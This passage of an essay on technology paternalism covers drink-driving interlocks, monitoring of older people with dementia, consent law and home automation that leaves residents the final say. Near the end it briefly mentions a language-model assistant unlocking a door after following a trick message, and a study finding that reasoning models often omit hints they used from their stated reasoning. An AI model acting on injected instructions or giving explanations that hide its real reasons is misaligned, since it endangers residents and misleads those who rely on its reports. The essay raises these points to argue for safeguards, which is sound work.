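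NHTSA values a life at about $14.1 million, which is $58 for each of the 240,000 drivers. The override is therefore worth having if being wrongly refused costs a sober driver more than $58 on average. In the third row, where more drunk drivers use the override, the threshold rises to about $175. Both figures are too low because they leave out injuries. Missing a night shift or being unable to reach a sick child at home could easily cost a driver more than this, while postponing a trip for milk would cost less. This is a reason to make the override a little unpleasant, as the flashing lights do, so that drivers with urgent trips will still use it and others may decide to walk.

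The second test looks better than either override, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If hand sanitiser vapour triggers both sensors, the nurse who has just cleaned her hands will fail twice and still need the button.

### Rules that nobody can break

Lessig, whose work Spiekermann and Pallas cite, argued that four things regulate what people do: law, social norms, prices and architecture, meaning how the physical or digital world is built. A speed limit depends on the driver's obedience or fear of a fine, whereas a speed bump slows even a driver who has never heard of the limit. In software, the architecture is the code, and Lessig wanted citizens to treat the people who write it as lawmakers.

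The law professor Jonathan Zittrain took this further in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008). He wrote that manufacturers could achieve what he called "perfect enforcement" by staying connected to the devices they have sold. They can design a device to prevent a forbidden act, remove a function after the device is in somebody's home, or use it to watch its owner. Zittrain worried that this would remove useful leeway in the law. When many people quietly break a bad rule, lawmakers can see that something is wrong with it, and the breaches do little harm in the meantime.

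The belt interlock doesn't fit Zittrain's worry well. It was one of the strictest rules American drivers had ever faced, and Congress repealed it within about fourteen months because it annoyed millions of people every morning. A strict rule that everyone feels may be easier to contest than a lax one. His worry fits better when a lock harms only a few people. If 0.5% of sober starts fail, the errors might fall evenly on all drivers, at three or four a year each. Or they might all fall on one driver in 200, whose breath or skin the sensor always misreads, so she can never start her car. The average is the same, but in the second case 199 out of 200 drivers have no failures to complain to Congress about.

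This also weakens one of the best arguments for locks, that they treat people equally. A police officer may let off a well-dressed driver and arrest a scruffy one, while a breath sensor's reading doesn't depend on clothes. But applying the same rule to everyone can still produce unequal results, as the Dutch courts recognised, and a sensor may have biases that nobody intended.

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword, in *Law, Technology and Society* (2019) and earlier work, uses the term "technological management" for measures that leave people only the permitted option. He fears that a community that relies on such measures will give its members fewer occasions to do the right thing because it is right.

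For drink-driving this objection seems weak. Someone who orders mineral water at a party because she is driving has made her choice hours before she reaches the car, and the lock never affects her. It takes a choice only from people who have already made the wrong one, and a pedestrian shouldn't have to risk his life to give them another chance to choose well. The more practical danger is that people will stop judging for themselves. The office workers in Milwaukee switched off their lights less often once a sensor did it for them, and a driver might similarly have a third glass because she relies on the car to detect whether it was too many. That would be a bad habit with a device that misses 5% of impaired drivers. Nobody has yet measured whether people would acquire it, since no such cars are on sale.

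Emergencies are the hardest problem for an absolute lock. A woman who has drunk two glasses of wine may need to get away from a violent partner, or drive a man with chest pains to hospital from a cabin with no telephone signal. If she breaks the law, a court can accept that she was avoiding something worse, but a lock without an override would prevent her from driving at all. Defenders of locks can answer that such emergencies are rare, that drunk driving is common, and that every exception gives drunk drivers an excuse. They are right about the excuse, which is why the override in the example keeps a record. A court could then hear the woman's reasons afterwards, as it does now.

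The promise of certain protection has to be judged by how locks perform in use. By November 1974, 59% of front-seat occupants were unbelted in cars that mostly had an interlock meant to make this impossible.

### Whose safety is the lock for?

The belt interlock was mainly paternalistic, because NHTSA introduced it mostly to save the people wearing the belts. Like the Alcokey, alcohol interlocks and the technology in section 24220 mainly protect others.

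Speed assistance and distraction warnings protect both the driver and other people. On an empty road at night they protect almost no one but the driver, while outside a school they also protect the children crossing. A camera could distinguish the two places to some extent, but the European rules apply the same warning in both.

Regulators have used a stricter device against a danger to the driver herself than against a danger to others. The belt interlock kept a lone driver from starting her car unbelted, while a European car lets her pass a school at 70 if she ignores the beeping. Spiekermann and Pallas's rule about harm to others would suggest a reminder for the belt and a firmer restraint near the school.

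A refusal that nobody can overrule is justified only if it protects others and the lock correctly identifies the driver as unfit. The evidence is strong when a driver with three convictions has just failed a breath test, and he can reasonably be left to find a taxi. A passive sensor in every new car would provide much weaker evidence about each driver. If its error rates were anything like those in the example, it should have an override or at least a second test.

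## Does the argument change for people who need care?

Spiekermann and Pallas say that people who drill without safety glasses have made their own choice. But a man with advanced dementia who puts a pan on the stove and goes to bed hasn't chosen to risk a fire, because he may not remember the pan. Homes for people like him are the hardest case for a general objection to paternalism.

### What the equipment does

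A fall detector, worn on the wrist or round the neck, calls an emergency centre when it registers a sudden drop or the wearer presses a button. Some cookers switch themselves off to prevent a fire. A medication dispenser opens one compartment at the set hour and keeps the others locked, so that nobody takes a dose twice. A GPS tracker shows a daughter where her father has gone, and sensors on doors, beds and the fridge record when he goes out, gets up or fetches food.

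Software then looks for departures from routine. *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life* (Lu, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues, 2025) describes an Australian system that spent 21 days learning how each resident moved about, washed, dressed and prepared meals. It graded later changes as expected, unexpected or very unexpected. If a resident's behaviour stayed outside the expected range for two consecutive days, staff phoned her or emailed her case manager.

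Only the cooker and the dispenser restrict the resident directly. The rest of the equipment is mostly input automation, and a relative or a call centre decides what to do with the information. *Placing assistive technology and telecare in everyday practices of people with dementia* (Lariviere, Poland and colleagues, 2021) describes one such case, drawn from 208 hours of observing ten people with dementia and their carers in England. William Anansi (a pseudonym) had a tracker so that he could go out when he liked and his daughter could find him if he got lost. One day he left without telling her, and the call centre located him at a market where he often went for Caribbean food. She phoned to tell him to come home, and asked the operator to tell him too, through the tracker's loudspeaker. He ignored the calls for ten minutes, then told her he had had lunch. Soon afterwards he appeared to be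 on a bus home.

He wasn't lost, and the tracker didn't stop him from doing anything. This isn't technology paternalism by Spiekermann and Pallas's definition, because a person made the decision. It is still ordinary paternalism if his daughter called him back for his own good, and she could do so only because the tracker showed her where he was. The tracker may also be why she let him go out alone.

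### The same evening at thirty and at eighty

The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Paternalistic AI*, a blog post about AI in aged care, asks readers to imagine being thirty and taking a long bath after a stressful day. After half an hour, alarms go off and the phone rings because sensors have alerted their family to an unusually long bathroom visit. Later, a glass of wine brings a warning on their smartwatch. A digital assistant adds that drinking wine several days in a row is bad for their health and may affect their life insurance. It advises them to put the wine back and go to bed, or it will notify their family and doctor. The post then asks whether the scene would look different if they were eighty.

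The post summarises a paper its author wrote with Tenzin Wangmo of the University of Basel and Constantin Vica of the University of Bucharest. They argue that stereotypes portray older people as warm and likeable but also forgetful, fragile and incompetent, and that this mixture arouses pity and a wish to help, which lead to paternalistic behaviour. Designers can build the same attitudes into a care system through their own beliefs, their portrayal of its future users, or the data it processes. The system can then reinforce the stereotypes, even if nobody intended it to.

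This explains how a care system could come to restrict people too much, but it doesn't show that any particular alarm does. Some beliefs about old age are accurate. Zoellick, Lech and colleagues (2025), in *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service*, cite studies finding that about 30% of people over 65 living at home fall each year, and that the share rises with age. A long silence from the bathroom is therefore more worrying when the person is eighty than when they are thirty.

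It helps to consider the risk separately from age. A thirty-year-old with epilepsy could have a seizure in the bath and drown, so she has good reason to want a bathroom alarm. If she understands the danger and refuses the alarm, most people would accept her decision. An eighty-year-old who understands her risk of falling has the same claim to refuse one. The wine is an even clearer case, because she has had sixty years to learn how it affects her. The threat to tell her doctor puts pressure on her without giving her any new information, and the warning about insurance may not be for her benefit.

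### Which decision, and when

Soft paternalism, which permits interference only where a choice isn't informed or voluntary, could justify some of these devices for some residents. But someone first has to show that the resident can't make the choice herself. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, gives a usable test. It presumes that an adult can decide unless someone shows that an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate her decision.

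The test applies to one decision at one time. A woman with moderate dementia may know that she wants a bath and a glass of wine, but be unable to work out what to do about a burning pan. She may also understand an explanation of the door sensor in the morning but be unable to follow it by evening. Evidence that she can't use the cooker safely might justify a shut-off, but it doesn't justify tracking her walks.

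Under the Act, nobody may infer that a person lacks capacity merely because of her age or an unwise decision. In *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues (2025) report council figures from an English county they call Eastvale, where 77% of the people with home sensors were 75 or older but only 36% had a record of dementia. Some of the others had learning disabilities or other impairments, and the researchers advise caution with the figures. Still, anyone who assumed that an old person with sensors had dementia would often be wrong.

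A cooker can't assess a resident's capacity, but its design can allow for doubt about it. If it switches off when nobody has moved in the kitchen for twenty minutes, and the resident can switch it on again, it interferes about as much as the lifeguard who stops a tourist long enough to warn her. Removing the cooker interferes much more. Lariviere and colleagues describe this happening to Mrs Archer, a woman with severe dementia who lived in sheltered housing and whose cooker had an automatic shut-off. Her granddaughter was staying the night, started cooking and fell asleep. The smell of burning woke her, and she put the hot pot on the worktop, where it started a fire. The shut-off might have prevented the fire if she had left the pot on the cooker.

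The housing manager had the cooker removed, with the agreement of the family friend who looked after Mrs Archer. Mrs Archer kept saying that she wanted to cook her own food, and wondered whether the care worker would "cook her food right". A fire would have endangered the other residents too, so the manager could appeal to Spiekermann and Pallas's rule about harm to others. But her granddaughter had caused this fire by mistake, so it was no evidence about what Mrs Archer could do safely, alone or with a care worker beside her.

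### Consent in advance, and consent from relatives

A woman who has just learned that she has dementia can often still make decisions about her future care. She might agree to a tracker for when she starts getting lost, but not to cameras. In England and Wales, she can appoint her son as her attorney for health and welfare, which lets him decide for her once she can't. She can also write down her wishes, and whoever decides for her later has to consider them. But a legally binding advance refusal covers only medical treatment, so she can't use one to rule out cameras.

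The difficulty comes when she later resists what she once agreed to. Lillian Campbell, another woman in the study by Lariviere and colleagues, tore out the cable of her bed sensor. Suppose she had signed a form two years earlier accepting it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that decisions people make while competent should govern their care afterwards, because they express how a person wanted her whole life to go. The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied that this can sacrifice the interests of the person who now has dementia to values she no longer holds. For sensors, Dresser's objection seems strong. An old signature is a good reason to try the sensor, but a poor reason to keep replacing a cable that upsets her. (Lillian's son bought security cameras and watched her downstairs rooms from a monitor upstairs.)

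Relatives often have to decide without any such form. In England, a son has no automatic right to consent on his mother's behalf. He has to act in her best interests, which means considering her wishes and whether something less restrictive would do. This is difficult because the sensors also relieve his own worry.

Some relatives don't fully explain the sensors to the person being monitored. One family told Wherton and colleagues that they had described the sensors to a grandmother with dementia as "alarms for the property", because the real explanation would confuse and frustrate her. Another carer had installed cameras and told the woman she was looking after about them, but didn't think the woman realised that anyone could look in. The carer thought she "would be mortified if she knew". The family and the carer may have acted kindly, but the women's calm doesn't show that they accept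 being monitored.

British law now gives more weight to whether people who lack the capacity to decide about their care accept it. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that people are deprived of their liberty if they are under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, according to the government guidance *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*. The court assumed that people who lacked this capacity couldn't validly consent to such confinement. It overruled that decision in June 2026. According to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026), assessors now have to weigh the type, duration, effects and context of the restrictions, and a person without legal capacity may still be able to express acceptance of them.

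Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities called the judgment "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". They have reason to worry, because people who depend on their carers may go along with almost anything. But a man with dementia who is glad of his tracker because it gets him to the market has a view of his own, and the old approach didn't count it as consent. The case concerned a code of practice in Northern Ireland. The code's standard is "positive wishes and feelings" about the arrangements, according to University Hospital Southampton's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards (DoLS)*. By that standard, the grandmother's feelings about burglar alarms shouldn't count as consent to monitoring.

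### What residents unplug

Residents who can't refuse a system may still find ways around it. Detels, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiating autonomy and safety*, followed 21 older people in one housing complex for more than a year after a community organisation had given them free sensors. The residents were willing at first, including one who had fallen five times at home in three years. Eight months later, many had stopped using the mattress that monitored their breathing and heart rate. Ordinary movement often set off false alarms, which alerted their children in the middle of the night. One resident unplugged the mattress after his trip to the bathroom set off the alarm and led to a call to his son.

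People also changed their habits to suit the smoke detector, which reacted to steam. One cooked smaller amounts on a lower heat. Others moved the detector away from the kitchen, which stopped the false alarms but made it less likely to detect a real fire. Some kept devices they considered useless switched on so that their children would see that they had slept well and feel at ease. A resident with long-standing insomnia didn't want his children to see his sleep data.

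Detels and colleagues interpret the unplugging as reactance. This explanation fits the resident who wanted the alarm to sound only at home because "I can call the son myself". It is less convincing for those who found the mattress hard to lie on or too warm in summer, since a more comfortable mattress might have satisfied them.

Older people have a practical reason for wanting to look well in the monitoring data. Participants in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* feared that children who knew too much would "have the talk with them" about moving out, and they insisted on being able to turn the monitoring on and off. But sensor data can also lead carers to underestimate risk. One family told Wherton and colleagues that social care staff had relied on the data too much and played down the danger of a grandmother's wandering.

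Near the end of the study by Detels and colleagues, engineers gave residents access to their own sleep and heart data by phone. One man said the mattress had seemed "just there for my son" and that he now benefited from it too. Others still left their mattresses unplugged, and the smoke detector in at least one home stayed where its owner had moved it.

### Does monitoring keep people at home?

The best argument for monitoring is that the alternative may be more restrictive. A person who can't safely live alone may have to accept several care visits a day or move into a care home, where staff decide when she eats and who comes into her room. Wherton and colleagues spoke to a woman whose father had rapidly worsening dementia and refused all help at home. She said the sensors let him go on living alone, in "his own little weird world". If she is right, they restricted him far less than the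 alternative would have. Safety also made independence possible for one couple in the housing complex, who kept the mattress plugged in from the start because one of them was nearly ninety and had high blood pressure.

But trials have not shown that monitoring generally postpones the move. In the British ATTILA trial, 495 people with dementia received either a full set of devices with a response service or a basic set. *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being* describes the basic set as limited to an unmonitored smoke or carbon monoxide alarm, a key safe and a pendant alarm. Over two years, people with the full set moved into care at a 16% lower rate, adjusted for how well they had managed daily tasks at the start. The uncertainty range was 37% lower to 12% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. People with the full set scored slightly worse on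 a measure that combines length of life with their own ratings of its quality. Both groups had some equipment, so the trial measured the effect of the additional devices, and it doesn't rule out that these helped some people stay at home.

The telecare part of an older English trial, the Whole System Demonstrator, had 2,600 participants, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. Lariviere and colleagues' summary of the results says that telecare cost more than usual care and didn't reduce hospital use or moves into care homes, but slowed the decline in mental well-being. The trial excluded people with dementia.

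Results from more recent studies are similarly modest. Zoellick and colleagues compared 180 people aged 75 or over in and around Berlin, who had motion sensors and a fall detector for a year, with 708 similar people who didn't. The group with sensors had 11% fewer emergency contacts and 23% more hospital stays, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants weren't assigned at random. Because 82% had no officially recognised care needs, most may also have been too healthy to benefit much.

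In Lu and colleagues' randomised trial, with 130 people in the analysis, monitoring improved a score for care-related quality of life by 0.045 after six months. The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 0.08, which they considered clinically significant. After twelve months the gain was 0.031 and no longer statistically significant, but most of the later surveys took place under stricter pandemic rules, which may have hidden a benefit. The researchers found no difference in depression or in how well people managed daily tasks.

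The Berlin alarm records are also relevant to the bath scene. Of 1,897 alarms, 951 were accidental and 22 were real emergencies, or about 43 accidental alarms for each emergency. Fourteen of the 22 people went to hospital, and a quick alarm may have mattered a great deal to them. Another 14 alarms came from unusual patterns in the sensor data, much like an unusually long bath, and none was serious.

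Fall detectors don't prevent falls, since they react only after one has happened. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 review of studies in hospitals and care homes, found no convincing evidence that detection systems reduce falls or injuries from them. They might reduce the time someone spends on the floor. *Assessment of an automated telesurveillance system on the incidence of serious falls* cites research in which lying there for more than an hour raised the risk of dying within six months by 50%. Frail people are probably both less able to get up and more likely to die, so the delay may not account for all of that increase. Detectors can also miss falls. Violet Draper, a woman with mild dementia in Lariviere and colleagues' study, fell twice without hers detecting it. She didn't press the button the first time because she "did not want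 to be a bother", but she did the second time, when she had broken her leg.

Monitoring can also change how often people visit. One carer told Wherton and colleagues that sensors had saved her routine calls to check that a relative was all right, which gave her time to organise medical appointments and transport. Lariviere and colleagues report that after Arthur Clyde, a man with dementia, got a fall detector, his son began phoning at weekends instead of visiting. A son in Eastvale saw on his app that his mother's front door had been open for three or four minutes. She had wanted to see who was passing, and he told her not to do it again. He also said that the real problem was her loneliness. If he is right, regular visits might do more than the sensor to stop her leaving the door open.

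## How can a system act by itself and leave people the last word?

The residents who unplugged their mattress sensors overruled the system, but only by giving up whatever protection it offered. A right to the last word should give people more than that. Spiekermann and Pallas recommend, as Nova quotes them, that "there should be a general possibility to overrule 'decisions' made by technology", and that designers consider any exceptions very carefully. The abstract of *Technology paternalism* calls this a general "right for the last word".

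### What the wording settles

The recommendation calls for a "general" ability to overrule devices, which means people should normally be able to do so, though exceptions are possible. It is addressed to the people who design and regulate devices, so it doesn't give users a legal claim. People overrule decisions that have already been made, so the recommendation seems to let the machine decide first. For example, a house can dim the lamps without asking as long as a resident can turn them up again.

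Spiekermann later used "the last word" more strictly. In her experiment with a self-ordering fridge, the user had the last word if the fridge waited for approval before ordering, and the machine had it if the fridge ordered first and notified the user afterwards. Under the 2006 wording, the second fridge could also leave the user the last word, provided the user could cancel the order before delivery.

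The wording doesn't specify how long an override lasts. Suppose a woman turns her radiator up to 22 degrees at nine in the evening. If the schedule takes over again at ten, she has to get up and turn the dial again. If her setting lasts until somebody cancels it, the radiator may heat an empty room for weeks. A thermostat could keep her setting until morning and display when it will expire. But if the dial has priority over the app until then, her partner, who also lives there, can't turn the heating down from his phone.

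Some failures are much simpler. Rena Tangens's award speech, *Technology paternalism*, describes a kettle that beeps when its owner changes the target temperature, and she can't turn the sound down or off. It is hard to think of an exception that would justify denying her that control.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

The surest way to leave a decision with people is to ask them first. In *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), Bellotti and Edwards, two researchers at Weiser's old laboratory, argued that sensors can't detect everything that matters about a situation. A motion detector may register two people sitting still in a dim room, but not whether they are watching a film, comforting each other or looking for the light switch on their phones. Systems therefore have to defer to people, but without pestering them.

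Bellotti and Edwards proposed that a system should defer to its user more when it is less clear what she wants. If there is only slight doubt, the system may act but must give her an effective way to correct it. If the doubt is significant, the system should ask her to confirm the action first. If there is no real basis for a guess, it should offer her the available choices.

The right choice depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose a house is about to dim a lamp, turn off the heating, or unlock the back door for a resident who seems to be coming home, and is wrong 3% of the time in each case. She would give up 10 seconds to avoid a wrongly dimmed lamp, 10 minutes to avoid an evening in the cold, and 10 hours to avoid leaving the back door open to strangers. She loses 5 seconds if the house asks first, mostly to the interruption, and 8 if she does the job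 by hand. The house could also announce what it is about to do and wait for a veto. Glancing at the message takes her a second, and she sees it in time to stop seven mistakes out of ten.

The table shows what each method costs her on average per decision, in seconds.

| Method | Lamp | Heating | Back door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without telling her | 0.3 | 18 | 1,080 |
| Announce, wait for a veto, then act | 1.1 | 6.4 | 325 |
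| Ask first, and she reads every question | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask first, and she approves half without reading | 5.2 | 14 | 545 |
| Leave it to her | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The house should dim the lamp without asking. For the heating and the door, it is best to ask as long as the resident reads the questions. Once she starts tapping "yes" out of habit, it works better for the house to adjust the heating unless she objects, and she should unlock the door herself. If the house keeps asking about lamps, her answers about the door will also become less reliable.

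Amazon's Alexa has used both approaches. Its "Hunches" feature, introduced in 2018, can detect that a lamp is still on at bedtime and ask whether to turn it off. Since 2021, users have been able to let it act on some of these guesses without asking. This resembles older advice from designers of software agents, cited by Spiekermann, that a program should take over decisions only gradually and always offer a quick way to pause it. She also cites experiments in which people worked better if they could choose when to deal with an interruption. A system can save a question about next week's heating for breakfast, but it has to ask about an open door right away.

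A language model helps a robot ask sensible questions but makes it harder to tell when one is needed, because the model's output can sound certain even when it is unreliable. Allen Ren and colleagues addressed this problem in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). One of their robots hears "put the bowl in the microwave" and sees a metal bowl and a plastic one. The language model scores each possible action. The researchers had already tested the model on similar situations and chosen a cut-off that the right action would pass in, say, 85% of cases. If only one action passes, the robot carries it out, and if several do, it asks. The household can thus choose how often it will accept being misunderstood. However, the guarantee holds only while its kitchen resembles the test situations, and that may change if, for example, a baby arrives and the family's habits shift.

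*AmbiK* (2025), by Anastasiia Ivanova and colleagues, provides 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions for testing such systems, each paired with a clear version. It separates ambiguities about people's preferences from those that involve common sense or safety, which is useful for deciding when a robot should ask. Only the resident knows which mug she wants, so the robot should ask her. But it should understand why a plastic bowl can't go in a hot oven, without her explaining, before it is allowed to use one.

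People's approval is also only as good as their understanding of what they approve. For *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people work with a language-model assistant on six everyday tasks, some of them risky, such as paying a credit card bill. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation, with people involved to varying degrees at each stage. This worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where the execution required it. But they easily trusted flawed plans that looked plausible. A home assistant that shows people a plausible five-step plan for the evening could therefore get their approval even if step four is a mistake. The participants might have read the plans more carefully if their own money had been at stake.

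### Delay, undo and a switch that still works

Giving people time to veto an action works when the action is slow or can wait. A house can announce at noon that it will lower the blinds in ten minutes, but an emergency brake must act immediately. The message also has to reach somebody who is awake, at home and entitled to object. If it goes only to the person who set up the account, everyone else in the room will see the blinds come down without explanation.

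Undo needs less attention, since people act only when something has gone wrong. It works for lamps, blinds and music, and for a grocery order until the shop has packed it, but not for a door left unlocked all night, because locking it in the morning won't recover anything that was stolen. Undo is also hard when one request has several effects. A resident who asks an assistant for a "cosy evening" needs a single command that reverses everything it did, including the extra heating she hasn't noticed. But if her partner has since turned one lamp up to read, restoring the old settings would overrule him. The house could list the changes and let her deselect his lamp, but that would give her another small decision to make.

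All these methods fail if the command can't reach the device. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud-computing business disrupted services around the world, including the one that controls Eight Sleep's heated and cooled mattress covers. Some owners reported that their beds were stuck at an uncomfortable temperature or in a raised position. Eight Sleep apologised and added a way to control the bed directly from a phone over Bluetooth. Owners could have unplugged the device, but then they would have had no heating or cooling.

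A button on the bed would have been more reliable than either. Buttons, dials and keys cost the manufacturer money and may spoil the look of the product, and someone has to design them so that they don't conflict with the automation. But they work during a network failure and after the manufacturer has closed its servers, and a guest can use them without an account. Physical controls seem a reasonable minimum for heating, light, doors and anything a person lies or sits in.

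### Limits set in advance

A resident can also decide once what the system may never do. She might forbid it to let the bedroom fall below 16 degrees, to spend more than 40 euros a week on groceries or to unlock a door. German grid operators usually have to leave a heat pump or car charger a minimum amount of power, which is a similar limit, though the regulator set it. A minimum of 16 degrees would also protect the woman asleep with flu, who cannot answer a question or respond to a message with a veto.

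Deciding in advance what a system may do takes work. Spiekermann discusses a system that reminds people of activities such as taking medicine, and suggests that they could specify beforehand which patterns should trigger a reminder. She notes that this makes the system more work to set up. People also have to foresee what could go wrong. A family that sets its house never to unlock a door may regret it when a pipe bursts and a neighbour needs to get in. Manufacturers could help by shipping devices with a few cautious limits, which the owner can loosen one at a time as she comes to trust the device.

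Limits work best when the software that makes the decisions can't change them. An assistant based on a language model may be told not to unlock the door, but unlock it anyway because it misread a sentence or followed a trick message. Neither mistake can unlock the door if the lock doesn't accept commands from the assistant.

### Explaining what the system sensed

A resident who finds her living room dark needs to know what to correct. Spiekermann quotes pilots' most common questions about their automated cockpits, including "what is it doing?", "why is it doing that?" and "what will it do next?". Bellotti and Edwards wanted systems that act on their surroundings to give people similar information about what they know, how they know it and what they are doing about it. In the living room, a wall panel could display "No movement for 20 minutes. Lights off. Press to keep them on." The resident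 would then know that the sensor doesn't detect her when she sits reading, and she could move the sensor or the chair.

Nilsson ran focus groups with colleagues at the University of Nottingham in which 32 potential users discussed deliberately provocative scenarios about autonomous systems in the home. The participants' reactions showed that they expected such a system's behaviour to be legible, and the system to be able to account for it. They were only reacting to scenarios, so we don't know how many of them would read an explanation if the lights went out at home.

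Experiments suggest that the type of explanation affects how well people understand a system. Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of a system's decisions with various explanations, then tested their understanding of it (*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, 2009). People understood the system better and trusted it more when told why it had done something. They understood it less well when told why it hadn't done something else, though they still performed adequately.

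Later work by two of the same researchers found that explanations helped when an application was fairly certain of its conclusion, but harmed people's impression of it when it behaved appropriately while displaying low certainty. A house that correctly dims the lamps and reports that it was only 55% sure will look worse than one that dims them without comment. This gives manufacturers a reason to hide uncertainty. But the resident's lower opinion may be justified, because a system that was right by luck one night will often be wrong on others.

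Explanations can also reveal too much. The message "Heating on because Anna came home at 23:40" lets everyone in the house see when Anna came home. For most purposes, "Heating on because somebody is in the hall" explains the decision just as well.

A language model adds a further problem, because its explanation of an action may not give the real cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put hints in test questions and checked whether models that had used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a household needn't rely on that. If the system records the sensor reading, the command and the time as each action happens, and shows the resident that record, the assistant's later explanation is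 at most a convenience.

### Should people want calm at all?

All these methods rest on Weiser's ideal that computing should be calm and disturb people as little as possible. Yvonne Rogers, who studies how people interact with computers, questioned that ideal in *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing* (2006). She argued that surroundings which anticipate people's needs had proved extremely hard to build, because everyday life is too varied and people's intentions are too hard to infer. She proposed that researchers stop trying to make computing proactive and instead build technology that makes people proactive by engaging them more in what they are doing.

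One of her examples is the Ambient Wood, a project in which children explored an English woodland with handheld probes. When a child pushed the probe into the ground or held it up to the sky, it showed how moist or bright the spot was. The children then compared other places and discussed what could live there. The device did nothing until a child used it, so nobody needed an override.

Rogers's approach is most attractive when people value the activity itself, as some do with cooking or shopping. It suits learning, play and research, which are among the areas Rogers had in mind. It is less helpful for heating. Most people don't want to be more involved in running their heating, and the resident in the earlier example gained almost 15 minutes a day because her house made decisions without her.

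Rogers also included technology that persuades people to change their habits, such as exercising more. These devices keep people actively involved, but somebody has to decide which habits need changing. A display that shows a family how much water they use leaves that decision to them, but one that keeps prompting a teenager to get out of the shower after four minutes comes close to the paternalism that engagement was supposed to avoid.

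### Most shoppers preferred to switch the tags off

Spiekermann's experiments with RFID tags tested whether people want continuing control when they can easily opt out. After a sale, shops could use the tags to accept returns without a receipt, and a washing machine could use them to warn its owner about a delicate shirt. But strangers could read the tags too. Spiekermann and the computer scientist Oliver Berthold had developed a scheme in which every tag stopped responding at the shop exit and its owner could reactivate it with a password. In an alternative scheme, a software agent on the owner's mobile phone answered tag readers according to her preferences and notified her of each reading.

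The first study had 234 participants in Berlin, and the second had 306 from four German regions. Each participant watched a film about tagged goods that ended with the shop leaving the tags on, destroying them, or offering one of the two schemes. The 337 people who saw an ending with a scheme then marked a scale from 1 (destroy the tags) to 11 (keep them and use the scheme).

Spiekermann reports that 70% of participants in the first study and 61% in the second clearly preferred to destroy the tags. In the first study, the average score was 4.0 for the password scheme and 3.3 for the phone agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even people who valued the services more than average leaned towards destroying the tags, with scores of 5.6 and 4.4.

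In the second study, 108 people preferred to destroy the tags and explained why. About 70% of them distrusted the protection, for example because somebody might hack the password, and another 21% worried about what the tags would do to society. Only three mentioned the bother or pitfalls of managing passwords, so these answers don't support the conclusion that people won't give attention to control. People found both schemes rather easy to use but still felt helpless.

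The experiments also leave open whether attention matters, because the film made both schemes look effortless and nobody had to type a password for every shirt for a month. Spiekermann asks whether the benefits of the tags would be worth the attention that any such scheme requires. The answers do suggest that people want control they can rely on without having to keep checking it. A shopper who has a tag destroyed decides once, but with a sleeping tag she has to go on trusting the password, the shop and the engineers for as long as she wears the shirt.

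The result is more credible because it disappointed the people behind the study. Metro, the retailer that paid for the experiments, had an interest in keeping the tags active, and Spiekermann and Berthold had patented parts of the password scheme. But 81% to 86% of participants had never heard of RFID, so they based their judgement on a short film that mentioned attacks on their privacy. People who had used the tags for a year without trouble might be less inclined to destroy them.

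At home, the closest equivalent of destroying the tag is a switch that cuts power to a speaker's microphone. An app setting that turns off listening gives the owner finer control, since she could allow listening in the kitchen only on weekdays. She may still prefer the switch because she can see what it does.

### Four tests and one smart lock

Being able to leave is also one of four tests that the digital-identity specialist Martina Kolpondinos proposed in an article in March 2026. She had spent 15 months in the team developing Switzerland's electronic identity card. Christopher Allen, who works in the same field, phrases the tests as questions in his response, also called *Technology paternalism*: can people override the system's decision, contest it, inspect the reasoning, and leave without losing everything?

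A couple might rent a flat with a motorised lock on the front door. The door locks by itself thirty seconds after it closes and opens with a code or a phone. After three wrong codes, no code works for fifteen minutes. The manufacturer advertises these features as protection against burglars. One evening, the woman takes the rubbish down without her phone, and the lock rejects her code.

| Test | The lock passes if | It may still fail her because |
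|---|---|---|
| Override | A knob opens it from inside without power, and a key opens it from outside | Her key is in the flat |
| Contest | Somebody other than the account holder can decide who may enter | A decision on Thursday is no use on Monday night |
| Inspect | She can find out whether her code expired, was mistyped or was deleted | The same log tells her partner when she comes home |
| Exit | The couple can fit another lock or use another company's app and keep their codes | Only the account holder can start the transfer |

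Residents should always be able to override an automatic door lock from inside, since they may need to escape from a fire. From outside, only the people who live there should be able to override it, because otherwise a burglar could too. The lock has no perfect way to recognise residents, and leaving a spare key with a neighbour solves that problem better than most software would.

Explaining why the lock refused a code can also create a security risk. If the keypad displays "code expired", a former lodger with bad intentions learns that he has the right door and that his code once worked. The keypad could give no reason, while the app shows both residents what happened. This works only if each resident has their own account, which they should have for the other three tests as well.

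Contesting a refusal matters most if the partner deleted her code on purpose. The manufacturer may recognise only the name on the account, but the landlord or a court can look at the lease. Meeting this test therefore requires a person with the authority to decide and a way to let her in until they do.

Garden Patch's *Technology Paternalism Masks Coercion*, an online note on the article, treats a system that fails any one of the four tests as paternalistic. This is too broad, because an ordinary lock from 1950 has no appeals procedure and explains nothing, yet nobody would call it paternalistic. The tests measure how much control people have, but not why they lack it. They are more useful as a checklist for buying a lock, because each one gives the buyer a question that a shop assistant should be able to answer.

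### What European law gives a resident

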